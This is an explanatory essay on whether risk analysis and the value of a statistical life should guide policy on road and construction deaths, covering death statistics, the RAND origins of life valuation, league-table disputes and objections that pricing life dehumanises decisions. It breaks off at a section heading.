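# Should Risk Analysis of Road Deaths and Construction Accidents Guide Moral and Policy Choices?

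## How deaths on roads and building sites become numbers

Quantitative risk analysis estimates how likely a harm is and how many people it will kill or injure, usually per year or per unit of activity. Transport ministries, engineers and workplace regulators use it when they set speed limits, place crash barriers or decide how much protection a building site needs. Almost all of these decisions change how many people die. A faster road usually kills more of its users than a slower one, and a large enough dam will probably kill some of its builders.

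Few people object to estimating these deaths, but they disagree about what a government may do with the estimates, especially whether it may put a money value on a death and decide by the total alone. Some economists and philosophers hold that planners trade lives against time and money whether they admit it or not, and so should do it openly and consistently. Critics reply that pricing life degrades the decision, that small gains to many people cannot justify a death, or that safety requires fixed limits that no calculation may override.

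### The scale of the hazard

The World Health Organization estimated in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) that 1.16 million people died on the world's roads in 2025. A different estimate, 1.34 million for 2023, appears in Health Policy Watch's *World commits to cut traffic deaths but US records lone vote*. Many countries do not register every death, so researchers estimate the missing ones, using different models. Health Policy Watch also reports 43.8 road deaths per 100,000 people in low-income countries and 7.5 in high-income ones.

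An estimated 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in the United States in 2025, about 6.7% fewer than the year before, according to *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Great Britain had 1,538 road deaths in 2025, as Highways reported in *Official figures show patchy progress on road safety*, and the Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain 2025* puts the distance driven at 342.6 billion vehicle miles. Together these figures give about 0.45 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, less than half the American rate.

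Far fewer people die on building sites than on roads, but far fewer people work on building sites than use roads. In 2024, 1,034 American construction workers died on the job, or 9.2 per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers, according to the trade publication Construction Dive. The average across all American jobs was 3.3, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). In Great Britain, 25 construction workers died on the job between April 2025 and March 2026, according to provisional figures in *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator. That is 1.23 per 100,000 construction workers, compared with 0.37 across all industries.

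The sevenfold gap between American and British death rates on building sites comes partly from differences in what each country counts. HSE leaves out workers who die in crashes on public roads, while the American census includes them, along with homicides and drug overdoses at work. Transportation incidents make up 38% of all American work deaths. Some of the gap is surely real, but these figures are not enough to work out how much. Neither country's count covers slow deaths from disease, which in Britain far outnumber fatal accidents. HSE estimates that past exposure at work, mainly to chemicals and dust, causes around 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, compared with 126 fatal accidents to workers across all industries.

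The choice between a count and a rate can also change the conclusion. Between 2011 and 2025 the number of people dying on the world's roads fell by 9%, while deaths per head of population fell by 21%, as the road safety charity iRAP noted in *WHO new data*. Readers need the count to judge how much harm is left to prevent, and the rate to judge whether a given person has become safer. British farming, forestry and fishing have slightly fewer deaths than construction (22 against 25) but more than six times the risk per worker.

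### From past accidents to expected deaths

The basic calculation multiplies exposure by probability:

expected deaths = amount of activity × risk of death per unit of activity

Suppose a dam needs 2,000 workers for five years, which is 10,000 worker-years. At the American construction rate of 9.2 deaths per 100,000 worker-years, the expected number of deaths is 0.92. This is an average, so across ten such dams a planner should expect about nine deaths, without knowing which dams will have them. A careful planner would also adjust the rate, since an industry average combines tunnelling and work at height with safer jobs such as fitting kitchens.

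To judge a design change, the analyst also needs to estimate the share of those deaths it would prevent. For example, 11,000 vehicles a day on a five-mile stretch of undivided road travel a total of about 20 million miles a year. If past records suggest one death per 100 million vehicle miles, the analyst would expect 0.2 deaths a year, or four over the twenty-year life of a crash barrier. If engineers expect the barrier to halve the deaths, it would prevent two. That forecast is based on what happened after engineers put similar barriers on similar roads, and it may be wrong for this one.

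Yearly death totals are surprisingly steady when the numbers are large. When the philosopher Wolff wrote *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, about 3,500 people were dying on British roads each year, and Wolff thought the next year's total would almost certainly be between 3,000 and 4,000. The toll has more than halved since then, but it still changes little from year to year, and the 2025 figure was 4% below the 2024 figure.

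Small totals vary much more in proportion to their size. When deaths occur independently of one another, the typical chance variation in a yearly count is roughly the square root of the expected number. For 1,538 road deaths that is about 39, or 2.5%. For construction in Britain, where the five-year average is 37 deaths a year, it is about six, or 16%. HSE publishes five-year averages for this reason. Clark, in *Construction deaths halve in two years*, reported a fall from 51 deaths to 35 and then to 25. If the average had stayed at 37, chance alone would not often produce a count as high as 51 or as low as 25, so sites may well have become safer, but "halved" probably overstates the improvement.

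An expected number of deaths also doesn't show whether people die one at a time or all at once. Wolff imagines a nuclear accident that happens once in a hundred thousand years and kills a hundred thousand people. The reactor would kill nobody in nearly every year, yet its expected toll is one death a year, the same as for a minor hazard that kills about one person every year. The collapse of a large dam or a crowded bridge is likewise rare and kills many people at once. Wolff doubts that one method of evaluation suits both kinds of risk. Most of what follows concerns the steady kind, where people die in ones and twos.

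The barrier would prevent two *statistical deaths*. Each is one expected death, spread as small risks over many people, with no victim known in advance. An *identified life* is a known person in danger, such as a miner trapped underground, and Wolff remarks that the authorities rarely mention the cost of rescue in such cases. *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, by the economist Schelling (1968), illustrates the contrast with a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. Many strangers will send money for her, but hardly any will do so if told that, without a new sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts will decline and a few more patients will die.

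Road deaths sit a little awkwardly in this scheme, because they are so regular. In Wolff's words on the yearly toll, it is close to a case where we know how many will die and "just do not know who they are yet". (Whether that gives the future victims a stronger moral claim is one of the points on which philosophers divide.)

### Counting, comparing, pricing and deciding

People who argue about "putting a price on life" are often arguing about different things. An official considering the barrier can do any of four things with its expected deaths, and being willing to do one doesn't commit anyone to doing the next.

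Counting means estimating how many deaths a measure would prevent, for example that a new barrier would prevent two deaths over twenty years. It involves no money and no judgement about how much the deaths matter.

Comparing deaths with deaths means working out which of two courses leaves more people alive. If workers installing the barrier face an expected 0.05 deaths in total, the two deaths it prevents outweigh the 0.05 it causes. The comparison also works between safety measures that compete for the same budget. In Conversable Economist's *Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)* (2023), an economics blog post, one regulation costs $100,000 for each life saved and another costs $100 million. The money that saves one person under the expensive rule would save a thousand under the cheap one, provided the cheap rule can be extended that far. An official can move the money without an opinion on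 what a life is worth in dollars, as long as they think more survivors are better than fewer.

Pricing is hard to avoid when the money could instead go to something unrelated to safety, such as a school or a tax cut, because somebody has to decide how much to give up for each expected death prevented. This is true even if nobody names a figure. A government that rejects the barrier at $10 million per death prevented, purely because of the expense, has acted as though preventing a death there were worth less than $10 million. Economists use the term *implied value of life* for the money or time per expected death that a decision reveals, whether or not anyone calculated it. In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* (1976), the economist Acton cited a study whose implied values ran from a few thousand dollars in highway design to over a million for a bomber's ejection system.

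*Cost-benefit analysis* adds up a policy's gains and losses in money, including deaths prevented or caused, to see whether the gains exceed the losses. A government that adopts whatever passes this test goes further and relies on *aggregation*, which means adding benefits or harms across different people and letting the total decide. Acton gives the standard theoretical defence. If the people affected would together pay more for a programme than it costs, the government could in principle charge each of them less than the programme is worth to them and still cover the bill, leaving everyone better off. The weakness of this defence is that the test does not require anyone to levy those charges or compensate the people who lose.

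A minister might accept a monetary value for statistical deaths, read the resulting total and still treat it as one consideration among several. Much of the criticism of risk analysis is about letting the total settle the decision, while much of the defence addresses the arithmetic.

### The value of a statistical life

The price that governments now use for an expected death is the *value of a statistical life* (VSL). It is the total that many people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. British officials call the same quantity the *value of preventing a fatality* (VPF). The formula is a division:

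VSL = average willingness to pay ÷ reduction in the risk of death

Suppose a safety measure would cut each person's risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, and 100,000 people would pay an average of $142 each for it. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and the measure would be expected to prevent one death among them. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore $14.2 million, which is also $142 divided by 1/100,000.

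The U.S. Department of Transportation's official value of a statistical life was $9.1 million for 2012 and is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department raises the value each year with prices and real incomes, using the method in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). HSE explained the British version in 2001, in a passage Wolff quotes, by saying that a VPF of £1 million means an average person would pay about £10 to reduce a risk by 1 in 100,000.

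Suppose the barrier costs $20 million. That is $10 million for each of the two deaths it prevents, which is below $14.2 million, so the barrier passes. Preventing two deaths is worth $28.4 million, which leaves a net benefit of $8.4 million. (A real appraisal would also include injuries and maintenance, and would discount benefits that arrive years later.) The result depends on the forecast of how well the barrier will work. If it prevents only a third of the four expected deaths instead of half, the benefit falls to about $18.9 million and the barrier fails, even though the value placed on preventing each death is the same.

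Alan Krupnick, an economist quoted in Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, says that "it's the value of reducing your risk of death by a little bit". The name misleads people because it suggests that a government would let someone die for $14.2 million, or that a person ought to accept that sum in exchange for being killed. Neither follows, because "per life" is a unit of measurement, just as a car can travel at sixty miles an hour without travelling for an hour.

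The VSL also makes sense only for small risks. In Wolff's example, someone might accept £1 to play Russian roulette once with a gun that has two million chambers and a single bullet. If attitudes to risk scaled up in proportion, the same person would accept £1 million to play with a gun that has two chambers and a single bullet. Plenty of sensible people would refuse, and Wolff sees nothing irrational in that. A VSL based on tiny risks is therefore no guide to what anyone would pay, or should be paid, when death is likely. There is also dispute over how well analysts can measure the VSL even for tiny risks, using surveys or wages in dangerous jobs.

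### From bombers to road barriers

*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces the idea to military planning at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that began with money from the US Air Force. In 1949, shortly after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike. RAND's analysts worked through more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and aircraft to find the one that would do the most damage for a fixed budget of dollars and fissile material. They recommended overwhelming the Soviet defences with large numbers of cheap propeller bombers, many of them unarmed decoys, a plan in which a great many crews would die.

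The analysts had given the crews' lives no weight because they saw no way to quantify them. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious, though they also preferred the newer turbojets and had other complaints about the study's assumptions. Leaving lives out of an optimisation like RAND's because they are priceless has the effect of treating them as free, so the cheapest plan will sacrifice many of them.

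Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND, responded within months. He wrote that a crewman might cost $10,000 to replace, but the Air Force might prefer to lose $15,000 worth of machinery if that would save the man. Hirshleifer argued that there must be some limit to the machinery it would sacrifice, and that planners should value the man at that limit, "cold-blooded as it may sound". The next year, he and several colleagues conceded that any guess at the figure would be very uncertain. In the meantime, RAND fell back on a more modest procedure, in which analysts would work out the cheapest plan for each level of casualties and leave the choice to the generals. The RAND economists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean still defended this approach in 1960 and denied that any single value of life was generally valid.

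But a general who picks an option from such a list reveals an exchange rate between lives and dollars, and Jack Carlson set out to find it. Carlson, a former fighter pilot, wrote a doctoral thesis on the value of life saving at Harvard in 1963, with Schelling as one of his supervisors. One of his examples was a group of dams whose construction killed more people than their flood control was ever expected to save. Carlson reasoned that by going ahead, the public authorities showed that they thought the electricity and irrigated land justified the net loss of life. That inference is safe only if the authorities knew the numbers. If nobody had estimated the deaths, the decision to build still implied a value of life, but that value is not evidence of what anyone believed.

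Carlson's own calculations used Air Force decisions. An ejection system for the B-58 bomber, which initially cost $80 million and saved one to three lives a year, implied that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at a minimum of $1.17 million, or perhaps $9 million, depending on the assumptions. The manual's instructions on when pilots should eject from a faulty aircraft and when they should try to land it implied a value of at least $270,000. These estimates are lower limits, so they do not contradict each other.

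Carlson also had the figures needed to calculate a modern VSL. Some pilots accepted an extra yearly risk of death of between 0.00232 and 0.00464 for about $2,280 in additional pay. Dividing the pay by the risk gives a value of between $491,000 and $983,000 per life, but Carlson did not do this calculation. Banzhaf's explanation is that a pilot choosing a job was weighing a risk, while an agency buying ejection seats was weighing a number of deaths, and nobody then had a clear reason to convert one into the other.

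Acton found that in the 1970s the most common formal way to value a life was still to add up lost earnings, a method already in use for more than fifty years. For each future year, the analyst multiplies the chance that the person would still be alive by what the person would earn, discounts the result because later income is worth less today, and sums over the years. Acton listed what this implies. A programme that prolongs the lives of fatally ill children is worth nothing, because they will never earn. Saving one worker on $10,000 a year is worth as much as saving two on $5,000. On the earnings tables of the time, a white man in his fifties was worth more than a white woman in her twenties. Wolff adds that if the analyst also subtracts what people consume, someone old or unemployed can have a negative value.

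Acton asked 91 people which of two patients a hospital should save if it could save only one. When the choice was between a man and a woman, both aged thirty, 37 chose the man, 43 chose the woman and 11 had no preference. The sample is small, but it does not support the lost-earnings method, which valued a young man at about twice as much as a young woman. The method's deeper fault is that it measures what other people gain from someone's work and leaves out that person's own interest in staying alive.

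In a 1968 essay, Schelling asked what it is worth to reduce the probability of death, and to whom, leaving aside the worth of a human life as too "awesome" a question for economists. Schelling answered that the reduction is worth something to the people who may die. "Where life and death are concerned we are all consumers," Schelling wrote, and consumers show what they will pay for a little more safety through what they buy or what they say when asked. A retired widow with no earnings may still pay for a smoke alarm. This approach based the valuation on the choices of the people at risk rather than those of generals and dam builders. What people will pay for safety still depends partly on how much money they have.

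Banzhaf thinks the new phrase "statistical life" succeeded because it was ambiguous. Economists could measure attitudes to small risks, and the phrase let them do so while still appearing to answer officials' question about lives. The same ambiguity has annoyed the public ever since.

The idea later reached workplace regulation through a dispute between two federal agencies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration wanted employers to label dangerous chemicals and keep safety data sheets available, but the Office of Management and Budget thought the rule cost too much. According to Marketplace (2019), the answer depended on how to value the lives that the labels might save. The economist Kip Viscusi, who was brought in to settle the dispute, used Schelling's idea and looked for evidence in the wider economy of the price people put on risk.

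## The case for stating trade-offs openly

In the dispute over chemical labels, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) thought it too sensitive to put a value on life, so it counted workers' lost earnings and called the total the cost of death. This method still put a low value on life. When a new analysis used willingness to pay instead, the benefits exceeded the costs, and OSHA issued the rule.

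Several American scholars want such values stated openly, including Viscusi, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and the policy analysts John Graham and James Vaupel. They argue that money for safety is limited and that every decision about how to spend it implies some value for preventing an expected death. Where these values differ between programmes, they say, the same money could save more people if it were spent differently. But unless someone states the values, nobody can notice that they differ or argue for changing them. The claim that unequal values lead to avoidable deaths most needs proof, because without it the differences might be merely untidy.

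### Moving money between roads

The crash barrier costs $20 million and should prevent two deaths, or $10 million for each. Suppose the same highway department could also cut rumble strips, which are grooves that jolt drowsy drivers awake, along other rural roads at $2 million for each death prevented. It has only $20 million. If it builds the barrier it prevents two deaths, and if it cuts rumble strips it prevents ten. Choosing the strips therefore saves eight more people at no extra cost. In general:

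lives gained = (money moved ÷ cost per death prevented by the cheaper scheme) − (money moved ÷ cost per death prevented by the dearer scheme)

The answer is above zero whenever the two costs differ. So if a department has money in the more expensive scheme and could expand the cheaper one, it could save more people with the same budget. The comparison should use the cost of preventing one more death under each scheme. A sensible department cuts strips on its deadliest roads first, so each further mile prevents fewer deaths. Eventually the strips also cost $10 million per death prevented, and moving more money to them saves no additional lives.

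An official who accepts the American value of a statistical life should want both schemes and ask for a bigger budget, but even one who finds any such figure obscene has to explain why the $20 million should go to the barrier.

The proof holds only if the money can be moved, there are more roads worth treating, and the forecasts are good enough to rank the schemes. A highway department can shift funds between its own roads, but most of the cost of a rule on benzene falls on chemical companies and their customers, so repealing the rule would not fund rumble strips. With a fivefold gap, even fairly bad forecasts can be enough to rank the schemes correctly.

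The calculation also assumes that every death counts the same. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, accept that officials may have legitimate reasons to spend more on preventing some deaths than others, perhaps because a disease is especially painful or because its victims did not choose the exposure. They ask how much more. An official who prefers the barrier in this example has to think a death on that road is at least five times as bad as a death on the other roads. The eight lives are also a net figure, because the department saves ten people and gives up the chance to save two others. Arithmetic cannot show that the larger number alone justifies that choice.

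### From $50,000 to $12 million

Graham and Vaupel looked for gaps like this in real American policy. They collected 35 studies of health, safety and environmental programmes and drew 57 comparisons from them, usually between the existing policy and an alternative such as compulsory airbags or a tighter limit on a chemical. For each comparison, they took the cost, subtracted any benefits the original study had estimated other than lives saved, and divided the result by the number of lives saved.

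| Agency | Comparisons | Median net cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 6 | $50,000 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 29 | $64,000 |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 5 | $102,000 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 10 | $2.6 million |
| OSHA | 7 | $12.1 million |

Thirteen of the 57 measures cost nothing on balance because their other benefits covered the expense. An OSHA proposal to cut the workplace benzene limit from 10 parts per million to 1 was near the other extreme. It would have cost $34 million a year to run and, on one estimate, would have averted two cancer deaths every six years, at $102 million per death averted.

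Graham and Vaupel then compared these costs with the range of values of life that two careful surveys of the evidence had found reasonable, from $170,000 to $3 million. Only 11 of the 57 measures fell within that range. The other 46 were so cheap or so expensive that any value in the range would have led to the same decision. This ought to reassure people who distrust the money values, since the cost per life was usually enough to separate the good measures from the bad. But it cannot show how much to spend in total, so someone working down a ranked list still has to decide where to stop.

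Counting years of life instead of lives widened the gaps, because the average road victim lost 41 years and the average cancer victim 16, but it hardly changed the ranking. Graham and Vaupel acknowledged that their comparison was crude. Their table includes seven estimates of the cost of compulsory airbags, ranging from zero to $408,000 per life saved.

### The 60,000 lives

In the 1990s Graham and Tammy Tengs, a doctoral student at Harvard, tried again with far more data. For *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) gathered published estimates for 587 measures and revised them, where they could, to fit common definitions. Some measures saved more money than they cost. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills, cost $99 billion per year of life saved.

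Tengs and Graham also estimated how many more lives the same money could have saved, work that Tengs described in a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a free-market think tank. They had national figures for 185 of the measures, and asked experts how widely each was already in use. On those estimates, these 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Tengs and Graham calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measure first, then the next, until it ran out, would have saved 1,230,000 years of life. The extra 638,000 years came to about 60,000 lives a year.

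Tengs gives an example of a small transfer. Controls on radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million for each year of life saved. Moving $45,000 a year from these controls to sickle cell anaemia screening would cover the one in five black newborns who were not yet being tested, and those children would gain 192 years of life in total.

Tengs also tested some simpler rules on ten measures with a combined budget of $210 million. The existing pattern of spending saved 7,645 years of life. Funding the cheapest measures first would have saved 8,367, funding those with the largest total benefit 8,357, and funding those that reached the most people 8,999. Ranking by cost per year of life saved gave 9,325. That rule was likely to do best, since it is designed to get the most years of life from a budget. More surprisingly, the cruder rules would all have saved more years than the existing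 spending did.

### Heinzerling's attack on the league tables

The figure of 60,000 became famous, and Graham told Congress that the existing allocation amounted to "statistical murder". The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling challenged the calculation in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). She pointed out that 90 of the 185 measures were controls on toxic substances, and that 79 of those 90 had never come into force. No agency had even proposed the $99 billion chloroform control in the earlier study. Yet Tengs had testified that the calculation treated only 20 of the 185 measures as completely unused. The calculation therefore counted at least 59 controls that no agency required as if companies were paying for them, and so reallocated money that nobody was spending.

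Tengs answered that companies might have adopted some of these controls voluntarily, and that the experts had judged to what extent. Heinzerling doubted that firms would volunteer for controls costing millions of dollars per life saved. The doubt seems reasonable, and Tengs and Graham could have addressed it by publishing the figure they used for each control. Tengs (2002) responded to each criticism in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* but still didn't provide the figures, as Heinzerling (2002) complained in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*.

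Graham returned to the dispute six years later in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* (2008), arguing that a useful league table has to include some measures already in use and some not yet in use, because otherwise there is either no money to move or nowhere better to move it. That is correct, but Heinzerling objected to counting unused measures as used, not to listing them. The list of 185 also contains double counting, with the phosphorus-plant controls in Tengs's example appearing five times.

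Even if the figure of 60,000 deaths is taken at face value, regulators were not mainly at fault. More than half of the possible gain would have come from medicine, for instance from doctors advising more patients to stop smoking, and only about 5% from controlling toxic substances. Moving money around within the EPA would have produced less than 2% of it. Graham had used the two papers in testimony as evidence that the regulatory system needed reform, but Tengs told the Senate that they did not analyze that system at all.

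Some of Heinzerling's other objections apply to almost any league table of this kind. Cost per year of life saved leaves out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, which are a large part of the reason for controlling pollution. Tengs replied that medical and road safety measures also have unlisted benefits, though a helmet law does not protect ecosystems. Graham proposes to count illness along with death, deduct other benefits from the cost where they have a money value, and describe the rest in words beside the figures. These changes would help, but a league table would still compare life-saving programmes only with one another. Heinzerling asks why a search for wasted money should begin with these programmes rather than with tobacco subsidies and bombers.

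The treatment of time is harder to repair. Tengs and Graham reduced future benefits by 5% for each year of delay, so if a measure saves a 35-year-old who then lives another 42 years, the last of those years counts as about an eighth of a year. Cancer usually takes a long time to develop and mostly kills older people, so this discounting makes controls on carcinogens look expensive. Tengs defended it by arguing that if a life saved later counts as much as a life saved now, an agency should always leave its money in the bank to grow and will never spend it. Heinzerling replied that no agency behaves like this, and that pollution controls have to start now to prevent later deaths. Tengs's argument is a reason to have some rule for comparing lives saved at different dates, but it does not show that the right rate is 5%.

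The total of 60,000 is not reliable enough to use, but the inconsistency argument never depended on it. In Graham and Vaupel's older figures, the median OSHA measure cost nearly 190 times as much per life saved as the median highway measure. Omitted benefits would have to be enormous to close that gap. The bigger obstacle is practical, since a highway department cannot spend what a chemical company saves, and Tengs's figures do not reflect who pays. League tables are probably more useful for deciding which rule to write next than for recovering money already committed. Graham wants the Institute of Medicine, a scientific body outside government, to publish them regularly so that anyone can see which promising measures the agencies have neglected.

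### Values that nobody can correct

From 2001 to 2006, Graham ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Some American safety laws forbid officials to consider cost. Graham thinks such laws invite dishonesty because no agency can pursue zero risk at any price, so officials balance risk against cost anyway and give the public some other reason. People who want to challenge the decision can then dispute only the stated reason. Sunstein, whom Graham quotes, describes cost-benefit analysis as an effort to ensure that governments undertake regulation "with a firm sense of its consequences".

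An agency can also leave a number out openly. In January 2026 the EPA issued its final rule on pollution from new gas turbines without putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air. Milford (2026), a scientist with three decades of experience in such analysis, points out that the original proposal had included benefit estimates, made by methods the agency had been refining for a generation. The costs to industry are still in dollars, so it is easy to read the benefits without a figure as zero, as happened with the bomber crews at RAND.

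Officials can be open about trade-offs without being bound by the total. Graham favours a "soft" cost-benefit test, in which officials see the total alongside whatever it leaves out, such as effects on the poor, and may override the total if they explain why. Graham concedes that the test is vague about how much weight these other considerations get, but critics can at least see the figure that an official overrode.

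### Ignoring numbers as an error of reasoning

In the essay *Circular Altruism* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, offers a choice between saving 400 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500, with a 10% chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain 400, which Yudkowsky calls foolish because the gamble saves 450 people on average. He makes the same argument in *Feeling Moral*, on the site Read the Sequences.

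*Circular Altruism* then describes the same choice in terms of deaths. Five hundred people are in danger. Either 100 of them certainly die, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that all 500 do. Most people prefer to gamble when the question is put this way, even though the two versions have the same outcomes with the same probabilities. People who switch are responding to the wording, and Yudkowsky's explanation is that they are looking after their own comfort with the decision when they should be thinking about the people in danger.

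Switching choices when only the description changes is hard to defend. The claim that everyone should choose the option with the highest expected number of lives saved is easier to reject, because it depends on Yudkowsky's passing assumption that each further life saved matters as much as the one before. Someone who thinks losing all 500 people together is worse than 500 separate deaths could consistently choose to save 400 for certain under both descriptions. Graham has some sympathy with this view, and suggests that preventing a dam burst that would devastate one community may deserve more priority than preventing the same number of scattered deaths.

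The disagreement matters much less for ordinary road deaths. A highway department makes hundreds of small decisions whose outcomes are mostly independent, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out. If it always picks the scheme with the highest expected number of lives saved, it will almost certainly have saved more people after twenty years than if it had picked the schemes that felt safest.

### When there are lives on both sides

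Some decisions don't require weighing lives against money, because people may die whichever option is chosen. Graham gives the example of American fuel-economy standards, which roughly doubled for new cars between 1975 and 1990, to almost 27.5 miles per gallon. Manufacturers met the standard partly by making cars smaller and lighter, which gave the people inside less protection. Citing a National Research Council committee, Graham estimates that this killed about 2,000 more motorists a year, though two of the committee's members dissented. An official can't settle the matter by following an instruction to protect life at any cost, because dirty air kills people too. Someone has to estimate the deaths on each side.

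American airlines let children under two fly free on an adult's lap. A child seat would protect them better in a crash or severe turbulence, but the family would normally have to buy it a ticket. In 2005 the Federal Aviation Administration decided not to require child seats, reasoning that the extra fare would lead some families to drive instead, and driving is much more dangerous. Two years earlier, the medical researchers Newman, Johnston and Grossman had estimated that a requirement would prevent about 0.4 child deaths a year in air crashes. If more than roughly 5 to 10% of the families switched to driving, the additional road deaths would outnumber the deaths prevented in the air.

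The comparison therefore depends on how many families would drive instead of fly. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, has long wanted to require child seats on planes and doubts that many families would switch. If it is right, the rule would save lives overall, but its cost would still need to be weighed. Newman and colleagues calculated that, if nobody switched to driving, each dollar the rule added to a family's round trip would add about $6.4 million to the cost of each death prevented. At $200 a trip, that comes to $1.28 billion per death prevented. Requiring airlines to provide the seats free would change who pays but wouldn't make the seats cheaper.

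An aviation regulator that answered only for deaths in the air could improve its record by pushing families onto the roads. This counts against limiting its responsibility to air deaths, which some people would do because parents who decide to drive have made their own choice.

Deciding when to allow automated cars means comparing deaths now with deaths later. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND used a model to compare allowing such cars in the United States once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, in some by more than half a million over several decades. Part of the difference arises because cars that are 10% safer kill nine people where human drivers would have killed ten. The rest comes from an assumption that the technology improves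 faster once it is in use.

Kalra and Groves had very little crash data to work with. By January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Kusano and colleagues, researchers at the company, compared that record with human driving in the same cities and found about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. That is a far larger improvement than 10%, and if deaths alone fall by a similar percentage, delaying these cars will lead to more deaths.

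Deaths are too rare for that mileage to settle the matter directly. At the American average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over the same distance. A fleet would have to drive around 270 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident, from deaths alone, that it was safer than average. Waymo's record also comes from a handful of cities, mostly with mild weather, and it isn't evidence about another company's cars, which run different software. The RAND argument applies only to cars that are safer than human drivers, and a regulator often can't be sure of that until the cars have driven many miles among people who never agreed to the test.

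## The objection that pricing life dehumanises decisions

An official can compare road deaths with air deaths without putting a dollar value on a death. The crash barrier is harder because the official must weigh two deaths against $20 million, and many people feel that something is wrong with this before they check the arithmetic. They often call the calculation dehumanising. That word covers at least four complaints, which often need different answers: that money is the wrong kind of measure for a person, that life and convenience share no common scale, that pricing life is disrespectful and teaches people to care less about it, and that a formula lets officials escape responsibility for deaths.

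### Money as a measure of persons

People value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They use a car, love a child and respect a stranger. If someone wrecks a car and pays for another just like it, the owner has lost little, but no payment replaces a child. Kant wrote that whatever has dignity is "above all price". As the philosopher Maclean (1990) points out in *Comparing Values In Environmental Policies*, this means that a life is the sort of thing that has no equivalent, not that it has an infinite price.

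The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1993) applies this thought to public policy in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality*, arguing that human life should not be regarded as a mere commodity and that analysts who treat it as one overlook its place in public life. Ackerman and Heinzerling (2002) point out in *Pricing the Priceless* that nobody can buy the right to kill another person. Courts do award money for wrongful deaths, but nobody regards the award as a fee that made the killing acceptable.

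Economists usually answer that the value of a statistical life (VSL) puts a price on risks, not people. Cameron (2010), in *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life*, thinks the name has caused much of the trouble and proposes dropping it. Analysts would instead speak of people's "willingness to swap" other goods and services for a microrisk reduction, where a microrisk is a one-in-a-million chance of sudden death. The American figure of $14.2 million per life then becomes $14.20 per microrisk. Drivers would make about 80 million trips past the crash barrier in twenty years, so it costs 25 cents a trip and reduces the risk of each by a fortieth of a microrisk. That is $10 per microrisk, so the barrier still passes. Few people would find the sum offensive when an official puts it this way.

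The new wording would clear up a real misunderstanding but would not end the dispute. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried giving a lower value to the lives of elderly people because they had fewer years left. Banzhaf recounts how the public objected, Congress took up the complaint, and the agency had to drop the idea. People would probably have objected just as strongly to an announcement that old people's microrisks were worth less, since they objected to the ranking and not only to the vocabulary. Cameron also thinks economists are wrong to look for a single figure, because what people would swap for a lower risk depends on the kind of risk and on who faces it.

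The claim that only risks have a price faces a deeper difficulty. Suppose that building a dam will kill one of its 2,000 workers and nobody knows which. If each would accept the extra risk for $7,100, the total is $14.2 million, and the dam may well be worth building. But if everyone knows that the crane driver will be the victim, the crane driver will probably refuse any sum. The cost then becomes infinite and the dam fails the cost-benefit test, although it kills one person in either case. The philosopher John Broome raised an objection of this kind in 1978, as Greaves (2014) recounts in *The social disvalue of premature deaths*. Broome also finds it wildly implausible that a risk to life should have value while life itself has none.

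An analyst can avoid this problem by adjusting for how useful money is to each person. The crane driver's demand is infinite partly because the dead can't spend money, so it doesn't show that the loss is infinitely bad. But an analyst who makes that adjustment is now weighing the death itself. The claim that analysts value only risks, not lives, is therefore true of the survey questions but rather misleading about the decision.

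The economist Robert Solow gives a better answer in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), where he replies to one of the critics. The cost of one good thing is whatever other good thing people must give up to get it. Solow suggests that anyone who dislikes the phrase "willingness to pay" should read it as "willingness to sacrifice". The $20 million for the barrier could hire nurses instead, and the dollar figure measures how much nursing would be given up. Weighing two drivers' lives against a hospital ward sounds less degrading than weighing them against money, even when the decision is the same.

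This weakens the complaint about money considerably, but Anderson could still argue that respect for people might require a decent standard of protection for each of them, which a government should not have to justify as worth the money. In *Value in Ethics and Economics*, the book that contains the chapter on safety, Anderson looks for democratic alternatives to cost-benefit analysis. People at a public meeting about the barrier would still have to find $20 million, but they could argue about what the county owes its drivers as well as what drivers would pay.

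### Choosing without a common scale

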